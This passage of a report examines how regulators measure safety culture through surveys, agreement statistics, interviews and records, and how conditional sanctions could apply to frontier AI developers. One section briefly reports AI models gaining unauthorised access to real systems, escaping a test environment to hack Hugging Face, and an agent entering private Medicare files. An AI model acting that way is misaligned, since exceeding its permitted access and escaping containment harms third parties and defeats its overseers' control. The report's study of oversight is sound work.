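# Measuring safety culture and tying supervisory sanctions to it at AI developers

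## What safety culture is, and why regulators began to sanction it

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety competes with other goals, such as output, cost or speed. The term comes from the nuclear industry, and bank and airline supervisors use similar concepts. When some of these regulators find a firm's culture unsafe, they impose a sanction, such as an extra capital requirement or a cap on growth, and lift it only after someone outside the firm confirms that the problem has been fixed. Before using such sanctions on a company that builds advanced AI models, a regulator needs to know exactly what the company must fix, which is harder to inspect in a culture than in physical equipment.

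### The word that came out of Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its report on the international meeting that reviewed the Chernobyl accident. INSAG expanded on the idea in 1988. The industry then used the term more and more, although nobody had settled what it meant or explained how to assess it. INSAG tried to do both in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which defines the term as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants.

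*Chernobyl*, an account of the accident's lessons by the consultancy Aerossurance, relays a finding that largely explains why the accident called for a new term. The operators had put their reactor into a condition that virtually guaranteed an accident. Nobody had told the operating organisation how hazardous this type of reactor became at low power, and on a number of vital points the operators had violated no operating policy because nobody had set one out. An inspector checking for rule violations would have found none on those points.

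INSAG therefore asked for more than compliance. Good practices are essential, it wrote, but "not sufficient if applied mechanically"; staff must also be alert, think about their work and feel accountable for it. The group expected everyone in the industry to reply "But this is what we do already", so it described tangible signs from which an outsider could judge these attitudes.

Definitions have multiplied since then. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a page from the British rail safety body, lists several and acknowledges that no universal definition exists. One of them, "the way we do things around here", is so broad that it could describe any part of a firm's culture. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition is more useful to a supervisor. It describes safety culture as the core values and behaviours that come from a collective commitment, by leaders and individuals, to emphasise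 safety over competing goals. This draws attention to decisions where safety conflicts with other goals, and a sanction has to influence those decisions if it is to change anything.

### Practices, stated values and assumptions

Schein's *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) divides culture into three layers, from most to least visible. The first is visible practices, which he called artifacts, such as routines, organisation charts and observed behaviour. The second is stated values, the beliefs and rules that members offer when asked to describe the place. The third is unspoken assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they rarely think to mention them. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022), a report by the US National Academies, bases its account of safety culture on this scheme.

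On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A month later it described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which contains material for all three layers.

In the spring, before the disclosure, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and had set "strict exit criteria" for each team to meet before it returned to its old work. Schein warns that visible practices like this are easy to observe but very difficult to decipher. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, for example, but used them differently. OpenAI made a similar move around August 2026, when it shifted 25% of its production engineers to security work, according to its president, Greg Brockman, as reported in TheWrap's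 *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI acted after its own models had hacked another company. Anthropic acted before its incidents came to light, though by its own account its exposure was already growing faster than its defences. The number of engineers moved is not enough to tell whether either firm puts security first or is catching up.

Anthropic stated a value when it wrote that pacing within a company means decisions that "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". A nuclear regulator would want to hear almost exactly these words. But the value may not guide behaviour, since stated values can be aspirations or rationalisations. Schein's example is Hewlett-Packard, which preached teamwork while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

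Companies don't publish their unspoken assumptions, so an observer has to infer them. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes Schein's method, which is to look for conflicts between what the organisation does and what it professes, then ask what drives the behaviour. Anthropic reported that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence in the tests, the configuration of the test environment, and that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. An observer might infer an assumption such as "the set-up is sound until someone proves otherwise, and a warning is probably a false alarm".

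That inference is a conjecture. The reviewers may instead have had too much to do, since Anthropic also wrote that it had been producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Hiring more reviewers would help if overwork was the problem, but reviewers who expect alarms to be false would go on dismissing them. Schein thought it "especially dangerous" to infer assumptions from visible practices alone, because observers project their own reactions onto what they see, and he advised them to talk to insiders.

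His account of where assumptions come from also explains why they are hard to change. When a leader's proposed solution works often enough, the group forgets that it was ever a proposal and treats it as the way the world is. Later challenges to the assumption make people anxious, and they may distort the evidence rather than give up the assumption. A shortcut that has not yet caused an accident can presumably become an assumption in the same way, since each uneventful day counts as a success.

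### Safety climate and risk culture

Safety climate is what staff say, at a given moment, about how safety is treated where they work. It is the part of safety culture that a survey can measure. Some researchers use "climate" and "culture" interchangeably, but Schein regarded climate as a product of the underlying assumptions, and the distinction matters when a regulator wants to base a penalty on survey answers. In late 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed the roughly 7,000 staff of its aviation safety office, and about a quarter of them replied. According to press excerpts reproduced by the National Academies, nearly half of the respondents disagreed that the agency made data-driven safety decisions regardless of external pressure. This is an alarming finding about climate, but it does not show which assumptions allowed the pressure to influence decisions, or what the other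 three quarters of the staff thought. The National Academies concluded that surveys alone do not reliably assess beliefs that people take for granted.

Risk culture is the financial supervisors' term for the norms and behaviour that shape how a firm notices, discusses and acts on risk. It is broader than safety culture, because a bank can get into serious trouble through bad loans, broken laws or mistreated customers without anyone being physically hurt. Supervisors look for much the same things in both cases: whether bad news reaches people with authority, and whether any of them act on it when action is expensive.

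### Why a supervisor looks at culture at all

Rules describe acts, so an inspector can check whether a pump got its monthly test, and a firm that skipped the test can do it tomorrow. Suppose a firm misses an alarm in March, misses the deadline for an incident report in June, and launches a product without its safety review in October. The immediate causes are a tired operator, a confusing form and a manager on leave, and a supervisor can order a remedy for each. But if the staff involved all believed that nobody thanks the person who holds up the schedule, the next failure will occur in a department the remedies didn't reach. No single rule forbids that belief, and a regulator can't write a rule against every act it might produce, because nobody knows in advance what those acts will be.

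A sceptic can answer that any large firm has several failures a year and that an investigator with hindsight will always find a theme to connect them. "Culture" then becomes a name for whatever the investigation could not explain. This is a fair worry, so the supervisor should have to show that the failures share a source. If they do, signs of it should also appear in parts of the firm where nothing has yet gone wrong, and someone should look there before the supervisor imposes a penalty. Firms also still need rules, since part of what was missing at Chernobyl was a set of written policies.

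If a supervisor finds that several breaches share a cause, penalizing each breach separately leaves that cause in place. Australia's bank supervisor, APRA (2018), drew this conclusion about Commonwealth Bank. After an inquiry traced a series of incidents at the bank to themes such as complacency, APRA required the bank to hold extra capital until APRA was satisfied with its remedial work.

### A fine against a burden that lasts

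APRA's measure was a conditional sanction, meaning a continuing burden that ends when the firm meets stated conditions. An exit-on-verification sanction is a conditional sanction that ends only when someone other than the firm confirms that the problem is fixed. By contrast, a firm pays a fine once, and the amount does not depend on what the firm does afterward.

A small invented example brings out what this does to a firm's incentives. A genuine repair costs the firm 40 and takes twelve months. A sham repair (new policy documents, a training course, a committee) costs 10 and takes three months. One regulator imposes a fine of 100. Another charges 5 a month until an outside reviewer confirms the repair, so that the two penalties are equal after 20 months. Ignoring interest, the firm's total costs are these:

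| What the firm does | Fine of 100 | 5 a month until verification |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs nothing for three years | 100 | 180, and still rising |
| Makes the genuine repair | 140 | 100 |
| Makes the sham repair, and the reviewer accepts it | 110 | 25 |
| Makes the sham repair, the reviewer rejects it, and the firm then makes the genuine one | 150 | 125 |

Under the fine, a firm spends least by paying and changing nothing. It may still repair the weakness if it sees a high risk of another fine. But if the weakness carries a one-in-ten chance each year of a second fine of 100, a repair saves only about 30 in expected fines over three years and costs 40. Under the monthly charge, a firm that makes a genuine repair spends 100 in total, the same as a fined firm that repairs nothing. Repairing is cheaper than doing nothing for any firm that expects to be in business and subject to the charge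 for more than 20 months.

The monthly charge also gives the firm a reason to hurry. Each month saved is worth 5, so the firm would spend up to 20 more to finish four months sooner. That is welcome if the extra money buys real work. But visible practices and stated values can change in weeks, while assumptions, if Schein is right, change only as people repeatedly see a new way of working succeed. A firm in a hurry will therefore tend to finish the quick parts. It may do so without fraud, because managers may sincerely believe that the new committee is the repair. This is the mechanical good practice that INSAG had warned about.

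A firm that faces a fine gains little by faking a repair, because the fine doesn't depend on the repair. Under the monthly charge, a sham repair is the most attractive option in the table, though how attractive depends on how likely the reviewer is to spot it. If the reviewer spots a sham with probability *d*, trying the sham first costs the firm, on average, 25 × (1 − *d*) + 125 × *d*, or 25 + 100*d*. This is less than the 100 an honest repair costs whenever *d* is below 0.75, so in this example the reviewer has to catch more than three out of four shams to make the honest repair cheaper. If the firm certifies its own repair, *d* is zero and the sanction costs it 25.

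A heavier monthly burden does not reduce the share of shams the reviewer must catch to deter them. At 10 a month, an honest repair costs 160, a successful sham 40 and a failed one 200. The reviewer must still catch three in four, because a sham takes a quarter of the time and money of an honest repair whatever the monthly burden. A separate penalty for falsely claiming a repair does help. At the original burden, if a rejected sham costs the firm an extra 50, the reviewer needs to catch only half of them. These numbers are made up, and real firms also care about their reputation and the next accident, but the same reasoning applies. Unlike a fine, a conditional sanction gives a firm a reason to repair, but it also gives the firm a reason to pretend, and which reason is stronger depends on the quality of the outside check.

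### Why the question is live in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a lawsuit, California's attorney general blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI disputes the suit's allegations. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had got into private files of Australia's Medicare system without breaking any current law, and the Australian government now plans a dedicated AI regulator with powers to penalise (HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for tighter rules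 and pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards (Grande, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, 2026). Those pauses were voluntary, so each company decides for itself when to end them.

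## How to measure an organisation's safety culture

An outside reviewer can confirm that a firm has repaired its safety culture only if someone first established what was wrong with it. To do this properly, a regulator chooses which aspects of the culture to examine, surveys the staff and tests whether people who work together give similar answers. It then checks the survey results against interviews, meetings and records, and writes a finding that the firm can dispute. Few regulators take every step. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, evaluates surveys that plants have run but does not run its own.

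### Choosing the dimensions

A dimension is one aspect of a culture that assessors examine separately. The NRC calls its dimensions traits. Its policy statement lists nine, which the National Academies reproduce:

- leaders' safety values and actions
- problem identification and resolution
- personal accountability
- work processes
- continuous learning
- an environment for raising concerns
- effective safety communication
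- a respectful work environment
- a questioning attitude

The vocabulary that the NRC later shared with the nuclear industry adds decision-making as a tenth trait. Plants also assess their own safety culture. A draft procedure from their trade association, NEI (2009), covered who should sit on the assessment team and how the team should work.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) borrowed its ten traits from the IAEA, whose list closely resembles the nuclear one. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey for High-Performing Aviation* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned these traits into survey questions. They collected more than 700 questions from existing surveys and kept about 300 that fitted a trait. Independent specialists then rated from 0 to 100 how well each question measured what it was meant to measure, and the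 researchers dropped those that averaged below 70, leaving 146. Staff representatives then judged whether their colleagues could understand and answer each question, which left 75. This procedure removes bad questions, but it can't show that an organisation with a high score is safe.

APRA, the Australian bank supervisor, also divides risk culture into ten dimensions. According to APRA's *Transforming risk culture*, they cover how people behave and the firm's "risk architecture", meaning its policies, systems and committees. They include decision-making and challenge, risk governance and controls, and responsibility and accountability. *Risk culture 10 dimensions* defines another, performance management and incentives, as rewarding good risk behaviour and imposing proportionate consequences for bad behaviour.

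The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), starts from Schein's three layers and pictures them as an iceberg in *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, its handbook for other supervisors. The visible tip is how people make decisions, lead and communicate. Group dynamics lie below the waterline, and people's mindsets lie deeper still.

Elizabeth Sheedy and her colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney built a much shorter risk climate scale for banks. Its four dimensions are whether a unit really values risk management, whether its staff deal with problems early, whether they ignore or excuse breaches, and whether the immediate manager sets a good example. The questions cover the respondent's own unit rather than the whole bank, so the scale suits an assessor looking for differences between teams.

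The four regulators' instruments compare as follows:

| Instrument | Dimensions | Where the evidence comes from | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC inspection | Nuclear safety culture traits | Interviews, focus groups, observed work and meetings, documents | Weaknesses listed by trait, work group and management level |
| APRA survey | Ten risk culture dimensions | Every employee of the firm | Percentage who agree or strongly agree, compared with other firms |
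| DNB examination | Decision-making, leadership, communication, group dynamics, mindset | Mainly board members and senior managers | Red, orange or green |
| FAA survey, by Worthington and colleagues | Ten traits from the IAEA | FAA staff with at least a year's service | Ratings on a five-point scale, with a "don't know" option |

The lists overlap a good deal, but the overlap is weaker evidence for them than it seems, because the FAA's and the NRC's lists are closely related. The National Academies found no agreement across research and industry on which concepts of culture to measure. The FAA's researchers also found that some of their questions fitted more than one attribute. A supervisor should therefore use the dimensions as a checklist to keep assessors from forgetting something, rather than treat them as ten independent quantities. A firm that scores badly on both "communication" and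 "environment for raising concerns" may have only one problem.

A regulator also has to decide whether to ask every firm the same questions. Standard questions allow comparison between firms and from year to year. Worthington and colleagues warn against even small changes of wording, because these can alter the answers unpredictably. But standard questions can miss dangers specific to a particular workplace. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an aviation survey that has up to 11 dimensions and usually needs tailoring to the organisation. The FAA's designers kept a fixed core and added optional modules on subjects such as pressure and workload. This seems best for a regulator that intends to impose sanctions, because the core provides a baseline and gives firms no grounds to complain that their questions were harder than others'.

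### Surveying the staff

APRA has surveyed more people than any of the other three. In March and April 2021 it piloted a survey of about 40 questions with some 11,600 employees of ten general insurers, and 62% replied. Later that year it invited about 165,500 employees of 18 banks and similar institutions. APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture* reports response rates of 42% at the five largest and 59% at the rest. *APRA boss on improving the risk culture in financial services* (Libatique, 2022) reports that by November 2022 APRA had sent surveys to over 230,000 employees at 61 firms.

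A response rate of 42% makes a survey's results very uncertain. Suppose 70% of respondents say that they feel safe to speak up. The true figure for all staff could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the non-respondents feel safe, to 87%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but people who are afraid to speak up may also be afraid to answer surveys, so non-respondents could well feel less safe than respondents.

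APRA also included an "attention check", a question with one correct response, to catch people who were clicking without reading. Without such a check, a regulator could easily mistake their answers for real opinions. In the insurers' pilot, 20% failed the check, and APRA excluded their answers. Among the banks, only 6% to 7% failed.

For each dimension, APRA then calculated the share of respondents who chose "agree" or "strongly agree". In the pilot it ranked the insurers and divided them into quartiles. Ranking helps a supervisor with limited staff decide where to look first, but it is a poor basis for sanctions because a quarter of the firms will be in the bottom quartile however good they all are. A high rank doesn't show that a firm's culture is good either, and APRA noted that firms in the top quartile had room to improve on every dimension.

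The most useful results concern differences within firms, which show that a survey of executives alone would have given too favourable a picture. Three-quarters of bank executives believed their bank had committed enough resources to improving risk management, while staff in legal, risk and compliance were far less positive. Executives were also eight percentage points more likely than staff without management duties to give favourable answers about whether people feel safe to speak up and admit mistakes.

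Even these gaps need careful interpretation. In the insurers' pilot, legal, compliance and risk staff were among the most positive employees, which APRA thought likely given the nature of their jobs. At the banks, the same functions were less positive than executives, and APRA again pointed to their jobs, which give them a close view of what needs fixing. Both explanations are plausible, and the comparisons were not identical. But if the nature of a group's work can explain either a high score or a low one, someone has to ask the group why it answered as it did.

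The FAA's survey had a different weakness, in that nobody answered all of its questions. The agency surveyed its own workforce in one large division because Congress had ordered annual assessments of its aviation safety staff after the 737 Max crashes. Of 7,734 people invited, 2,879 (37.2%) gave usable answers. To keep the survey under ten minutes, the designers showed each person only two randomly chosen questions per trait, or 20 of the 75. Staff liked this, and the median respondent finished in 7.6 minutes. But without complete sets of answers, the researchers could not run the statistical tests that would show whether the questions group into ten traits. They recommended giving everyone every question next time. Respondents gave an average of only 2.67 out of 5 when asked whether managers would make meaningful improvements because of the survey.

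Anonymity involves a similar trade-off. If everyone uses the same anonymous link, people may answer more freely, but the organisers can't remind those who haven't replied, and one employee can respond many times. A unique link for each person solves both problems but creates data that could identify people. The FAA sent unique links, left the raw answers with a contractor and withheld results for groups with fewer than eight respondents. However, its report also describes the link as "anonymous". Employees who fear retaliation would want to know whether the link could identify them, and a regulator should tell them who can see which data.

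### Testing whether a team agrees

Safety climate is supposed to be something that people in a workplace share. An average can hide the fact that they don't. Researchers therefore calculate an agreement statistic, r_wg, for each team and each question. On a five-point scale the formula is

r_wg = 1 − s²/2

where s² is the variance of the team's answers. The 2 is the variance we would expect if people picked their answers at random, with each of the five equally likely. If everyone gives the same answer, s² is 0 and r_wg is 1. If the answers are as scattered as random ones, r_wg is 0. It falls below 0 when a team splits between the two ends of the scale.

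Take two invented teams of ten, who rate the statement "My manager would back me if I stopped work for a safety reason" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Variance (s²) | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| r_wg | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Share who agree | 40% | 60% |

The averages are almost the same, but the teams are different. Members of Team A share a lukewarm view. Most of Team B is content, but three people expect no support, so the average of 3.6 describes neither group. Team B looks clearly better on APRA's measure, which is the share of people who agree, but whether it is better depends on who the three are. If they all work the night shift, the "team" is really two teams with different managers, and the assessor should split it and recalculate.

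Researchers often accept an r_wg of 0.70 as enough agreement to speak of a team's climate. This cutoff is a convention, and r_wg itself depends on an assumption about how random answers would be distributed. Team A's r_wg of 0.75 assumes that they would spread evenly over the whole scale, but employees rarely answer that way, since many avoid "strongly disagree" whatever they think. If careless respondents choose evenly among only the top four answers, the variance expected from random answering is 1.25 instead of 2, and Team A's r_wg falls to 1 − 0.5/1.25, or 0.60, which is below the cutoff. An assessor should state the assumption and use r_wg to decide where to ask more questions, not as a pass mark.

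Agreement isn't the same as safety, either. A team can agree perfectly that nobody will thank them for raising a concern.

### The weak team behind a good average

This matters most when the team in question controls the dangerous work. Imagine a plant with 400 employees, all of whom answer the question about stopping work:

| Group | Staff | Average | Variance | r_wg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices and sales | 200 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
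| Engineering | 120 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Maintenance | 60 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Control room | 20 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Whole plant | 400 | 4.1 | | |

The plant scores 4.1 out of 5. Leaving out the control room staff, the group that could cause an accident, would raise the score by only 0.1. These staff agree with one another more than members of any other group do, which suggests that their low score reflects something they have all experienced.

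The NRC avoids this problem by not averaging. Its procedure lists three kinds of result as most worrying: senior managers whose attitudes and behaviour are inconsistent with any of the traits, weaknesses in most of the plant's work groups, and weaknesses across several traits in a single critical group, such as operations, engineering, maintenance or security. The invented control room would fall into the third category if it were also weak on other traits.

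Privacy rules can exclude a small team from survey results entirely. At the FAA's response rate, about seven of the 20 control-room staff would reply, and the FAA does not report on groups of fewer than eight. Nobody could calculate r_wg either, because seven people who each see 20 of 75 questions give about two answers per question. The FAA's rule is sensible, since seven colleagues could often guess who wrote what, but it makes a survey weakest for small specialist teams, which in many organisations do the most hazardous work. The remedy is to interview them. The NRC suggests interviewing control-room operators singly or in pairs, because they can't all leave their posts at once for a group discussion.

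### Interviews and observed meetings

A supervisor can learn from a survey that control-room staff don't expect support, but not whether they are right or what happened to make them think so. Some subjects are also hard to cover with a questionnaire. In the FAA's survey, some questions about organisational processes, such as how the agency identifies and resolves problems, drew more than 20% neutral answers or more than 10% "not applicable" or "don't know". Worthington and colleagues could not tell whether the questions did not apply to these respondents, the respondents were reluctant to answer truthfully, or both, and suggested interviews and focus groups to find out.

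The NRC uses its most thorough procedure, 95003, at plants whose performance has deteriorated badly. For each trait, it requires at least two methods and at least two assessors who gather information independently. The procedure calls an insight "reliable" if different assessors reach it and "valid" if different methods lead to it. If two inspectors each interview maintenance staff and hear that managers brush concerns aside, the insight is reliable. It becomes valid when another method, such as observing a meeting or reviewing documents, supports it.

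The NRC picks focus-group participants at random so that managers can't choose their happiest employees. Its observers use checklists of mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether a subordinate raised a concern with a superior, whether the superior's answer was open and non-defensive, and whether anyone discussed the conditions under which they would abandon the job. Observers also record whether a senior manager, a contractor or nobody brought up nuclear safety. Two observers can compare their answers, and a plant can dispute them one at a time, which they couldn't do with a general remark such as "the atmosphere seemed defensive".

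DNB examines boards more closely. Before an examination, its supervisors read about the bank and choose one major decision, such as a merger or a new product, to study in depth. They collect the minutes and scenario papers, ask each board member to complete a self-assessment, and then hold interviews, which DNB regards as the core of its method. Interviewers ask what the person did, what the board did and why, and they listen for recurring words. At one institution board members kept saying "respect", so the supervisors asked each of them what it meant. They concluded that the directors were still being polite to each other and that this was preventing plain criticism, and DNB recorded the politeness as a risk.

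Two supervisors also sit in on a board meeting. They pay little attention to the subject under discussion and watch who speaks and for how long, who gets the floor, and how others respond to dissent. Their presence might make everyone behave better. The chief executive of the insurer Aegon had wondered whether the observation would work, and said afterwards that within minutes it was "a totally normal meeting", though this is one executive's impression. DNB draws no major conclusion from a single meeting and uses it mainly to test findings from the other methods.

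DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) provides a good argument against relying on a board's assessment of its own culture. It reviews examinations of 19 banks since 2015. Roughly half had an optimistic view of their own risk culture, and at those banks DNB found an even greater shortage of critical dialogue and of room for the control functions to speak. The argument rests on this link between optimism and weak challenge, not on the proportions, which don't describe banks in general because DNB mostly examined banks it already had concerns about.

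In ethnography, a researcher spends a long time observing and talking with insiders. The National Academies rate it as the best way to reach deep culture, but also as slow, expensive and hard to replicate. Interviews with some observation are a compromise. A regulator could reasonably survey every large firm and reserve ethnography and interviews for the few where the survey, an accident or a series of breaches gives cause for concern.

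### Who should do the assessing?

A regulator can assess a firm's culture with its own staff or make the firm hire consultants. The regulator's staff have legal powers of access, can compare one firm with another and don't depend on the firm for their next contract. Under NRC (2020), culture assessors and those who lead them need separate qualifications, and a leader must already have taken part in such an inspection. But employees may be wary of the regulator's staff, because the regulator can punish the firm, which could indirectly lead to employees losing their jobs. One board member described dealing with DNB as a "charged relationship". DNB tries to ease this tension by meeting the management board before the examination and discussing it openly.

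Consultants may find it easier to get people to talk, and they cost the regulator less, but the firm chooses and pays them. The National Academies also warn that if management hands the whole task to outsiders, employees may conclude that it isn't serious, and management may feel no commitment to the results. They therefore want the organisation to keep ownership of the assessment. This is good advice for a firm that wants to improve, but it is awkward for a regulator deciding whether to penalise the firm, because the firm would own the evidence used to judge it.

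The NRC uses both. Under its parent procedure, it evaluates an assessment by a third party the plant has engaged, then scales its own assessment to what it finds. Inspectors check the third party's method and, according to NRC guidance on such reviews, interview staff to get their views at first hand. If the plant ran a survey, they check whether it tried out the questions on a small group first, whether supervisors stayed out of the room while people answered, and whether differences between groups could be due to chance. The plant remains responsible for understanding its own safety culture, but the regulator makes the judgement that has consequences.

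### Counting words and reading records

People know they are being assessed when they take part in surveys and interviews. Records have the advantage that the firm made them for its own purposes, often before anyone planned an assessment. Global Relay's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* mentions using an "unobtrusive indicator of culture", which is a measure taken from such records rather than from asking staff questions.

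The NRC's procedure contains several simple measures of safety culture. Inspectors can count how often managers emphasise production or safety in emails, calculate what share of annual performance reviews mention an employee's safety decisions, and compare how often managers mention deadlines and nuclear safety in meetings. They read a year's minutes of senior management and budget meetings for signs that safety took priority over cost. They also go through the plant's file of reported problems and assign each relevant entry to a safety culture trait.

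Suppose an inspector reads 200 emails that managers sent in the month before a restart, and finds that 150 emphasise the schedule and 30 emphasise safety. Managers have to discuss the schedule before any restart, so this five-to-one ratio is informative only when compared with another, such as the ratio for the same managers in a quiet month or for a similar plant before its own restart. Counting how often the word "safety" appears can also easily mislead, because it appears in both "Stop if you are in any doubt about safety" and "safety has signed this off, so no more delays". Someone has to read and classify each message, and a second reader should independently classify a sample to check whether they agree. Software could do the first pass over many more messages, though a firm facing a penalty would rightly ask how often it made mistakes.

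The number of concerns that staff report is also ambiguous. After its leaked 2019 survey, the FAA set up a confidential system through which its aviation safety staff could report concerns. By January 2022 it had received about 400 reports. The National Academies calculate that this is 6% of the staff if each report came from a different person. This could mean that many people saw something dangerous, or that many now trusted the agency enough to say so. A fall in reports would be equally hard to interpret. How long the agency took to answer the reports, and whether it made changes even when they were expensive, are better evidence.

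What an organisation rewards is some of the most telling evidence of its safety culture. At one bank where risk management was supposedly a priority, DNB found that senior managers gave close attention to commercial successes and none to business that staff had turned down as too risky. Employees concluded that commercial success mattered more. An assessor can look for the same pattern in bonus decisions, promotions and the chief executive's congratulatory emails, without having to ask anyone what the company values.

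The NRC also describes a method it calls an event follow-up study. Assessors take one event, such as an accident, a disciplinary case or a change of management, and trace it through interviews, documents and, if possible, observation. This can show how a belief led to a decision. The NRC warns that the results don't generalise beyond the situation studied, and that people's memories of the event may have changed. One badly handled warning is therefore a reason to look for others before drawing conclusions about the culture.

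### Writing a finding that the firm can contest

To reach a judgement, each DNB interviewer first sorts the evidence alone, so that the most senior person's opinion doesn't decide the outcome. The team then compares notes and accepts a conclusion only if several instruments support it. Colleagues who took no part in the examination and supervisors from the Dutch financial markets authority then question the findings. The team agrees on a rating and submits it to another round of questions. A red rating means that the institution must change its behaviour at short notice and that DNB may take formal action to ensure it does. Orange allows more time, and green calls for no intervention in the medium term.

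These safeguards operate within the supervisory community, so the people who challenge a finding may share the assumptions behind it, and none of them represents the bank. DNB discusses its conclusions with the institution and reports that institutions often acknowledge them. But a firm depends on its supervisor's goodwill, so its acknowledgement isn't strong evidence that the finding is right. The firm needs to be able to contest the finding when money or permission to operate depends on it.

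"The company has a weak safety culture" gives it nothing to argue with. The NRC asks its assessors for something narrower: a statement that a weakness in a particular trait, in a particular group, contributed to a particular deficiency in the plant's performance. For the invented control room, a finding might read:

> Fifteen of the 20 control-room staff told us, in separate interviews with two assessors, that they do not expect managers to support them if they delay a start-up for safety reasons. At eight of the ten planning meetings we attended, nobody discussed what would justify a delay. Over the past year operators recorded safety concerns before 12 start-ups, and managers postponed none of them. This contributed to the start-up in May with a faulty valve.

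The plant can contest each part. It might show that engineers had resolved 11 of the 12 concerns before the start-up, that the two assessors asked leading questions, or that the valve failed for a reason nobody could have foreseen. It might also argue that the answers reflect anger about recent redundancies. The NRC tells its assessors to disregard low morale unless it contributes significantly to a weakness in the safety culture, so they should have considered that possibility before writing the finding.

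To defend itself, the firm would like to know who the 15 operators were, but if the assessors told it, they could no longer expect honest interviews. An older draft of the NRC's guidance on focus groups even promised participants that the agency would destroy its records of who took part. The firm therefore can't question the people whose statements are used against it, but it can reasonably ask for the questions, the numbers, how the assessors chose whom to interview, and a summary of any contrary evidence. The assessors should base disputed points on the firm's own records wherever they can, since these involve no promise of secrecy and both sides can read them.

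A survey score can serve only as supporting evidence for such a finding. APRA says that its survey results reflect what employees think, are not its assessment of a firm's risk culture, and are not enough on their own to determine that culture. It does report a "clear correlation" at most banks between low scores and weaknesses that its supervisors had already identified, which is encouraging, but it gives no figure. Before a regulator that tied a penalty directly to a score of, say, 3.5 could address what the firm had done wrong, it would have to defend its choice of questions, its reliance on a survey that more than half the staff did not answer, and the assumption behind its agreement statistic.

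## Whether the measures predict accidents, and how they can be gamed

A regulator that penalises a firm for a weak safety culture has to believe that the weakness makes accidents more likely. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing safety climate surveys with workplace injuries, and they find a modest link. There is much less evidence that the surveys can predict disasters. None of the studies below was designed to test a survey whose result could cost the employer money. A sanction would give managers and staff a reason to make the survey answers look better without making the workplace safer.

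### Surveys and injuries

Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) combined 90 studies of workplaces ranging from steel mills to hospitals. They reported correlations, which are 0 when two things are unrelated and −1 when one always falls in proportion as the other rises. The correlation between one person's view of the safety climate and accidents was −0.14 (27 samples, 27,639 people). The correlation between the average view in a work group or organisation and its accidents was −0.39 (13 samples, 421 groups). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is about 2% for individual views and 15% for group averages. This is a good reason to look at team averages rather than individual views, provided that the members of each team agree.

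At group level, the link between employees' views of their managers and accidents was stronger when the accident counts came from medical or official records (−0.42) than when they came from employees (−0.21). This suggests that the link doesn't arise only because gloomy employees complain about their managers and also remember more accidents, though only two samples used employees' own counts.

Timing is a bigger problem. Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time, and researchers have often compared a survey with injuries that happened before it. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) therefore analyzed the two directions separately in *Safety Climate and Injuries*. A group's climate predicted its later injuries with a correlation of −0.24 (11 samples), and injuries predicted the group's later climate slightly better, at −0.29 (10 samples). The margins of error overlap heavily,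 so the difference could easily be due to chance. *How is safety climate formed* (He, 2019) cites these meta-analyses to call climate a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes, but that description leaves out the finding that injuries also predict later climate.

Employees who have just seen a colleague get hurt will probably rate safety lower, so a survey taken after an accident partly measures the accident. After two years without an accident, their ratings may recover even though managers have changed nothing. A regulator that lifts a sanction when scores recover may therefore be rewarding a developer for good luck.

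A correlation of −0.24 is also too weak to sort firms into good and bad. If climate and injuries both follow a bell curve, about 58% of the groups in the worse half for climate will also be in the worse half for later injuries, compared with 50% by chance. A regulator that penalised the whole worse half for climate would penalise many groups with fewer injuries than average.

The more employees thought management was committed to safety, the fewer injuries followed (a correlation of −0.30). This was the only aspect of safety climate for which Beus and colleagues found a link with injuries that held up across workplaces. Many questionnaires also ask how dangerous the job is. Firefighters would call their work dangerous under any management, so these questions inflate the link with injuries without measuring culture. Beus and colleagues also found that prediction weakened as the follow-up grew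 longer. The average follow-up was only about nine months, so a regulator shouldn't rely on a survey from two years ago.

### Testing the idea on nuclear plants

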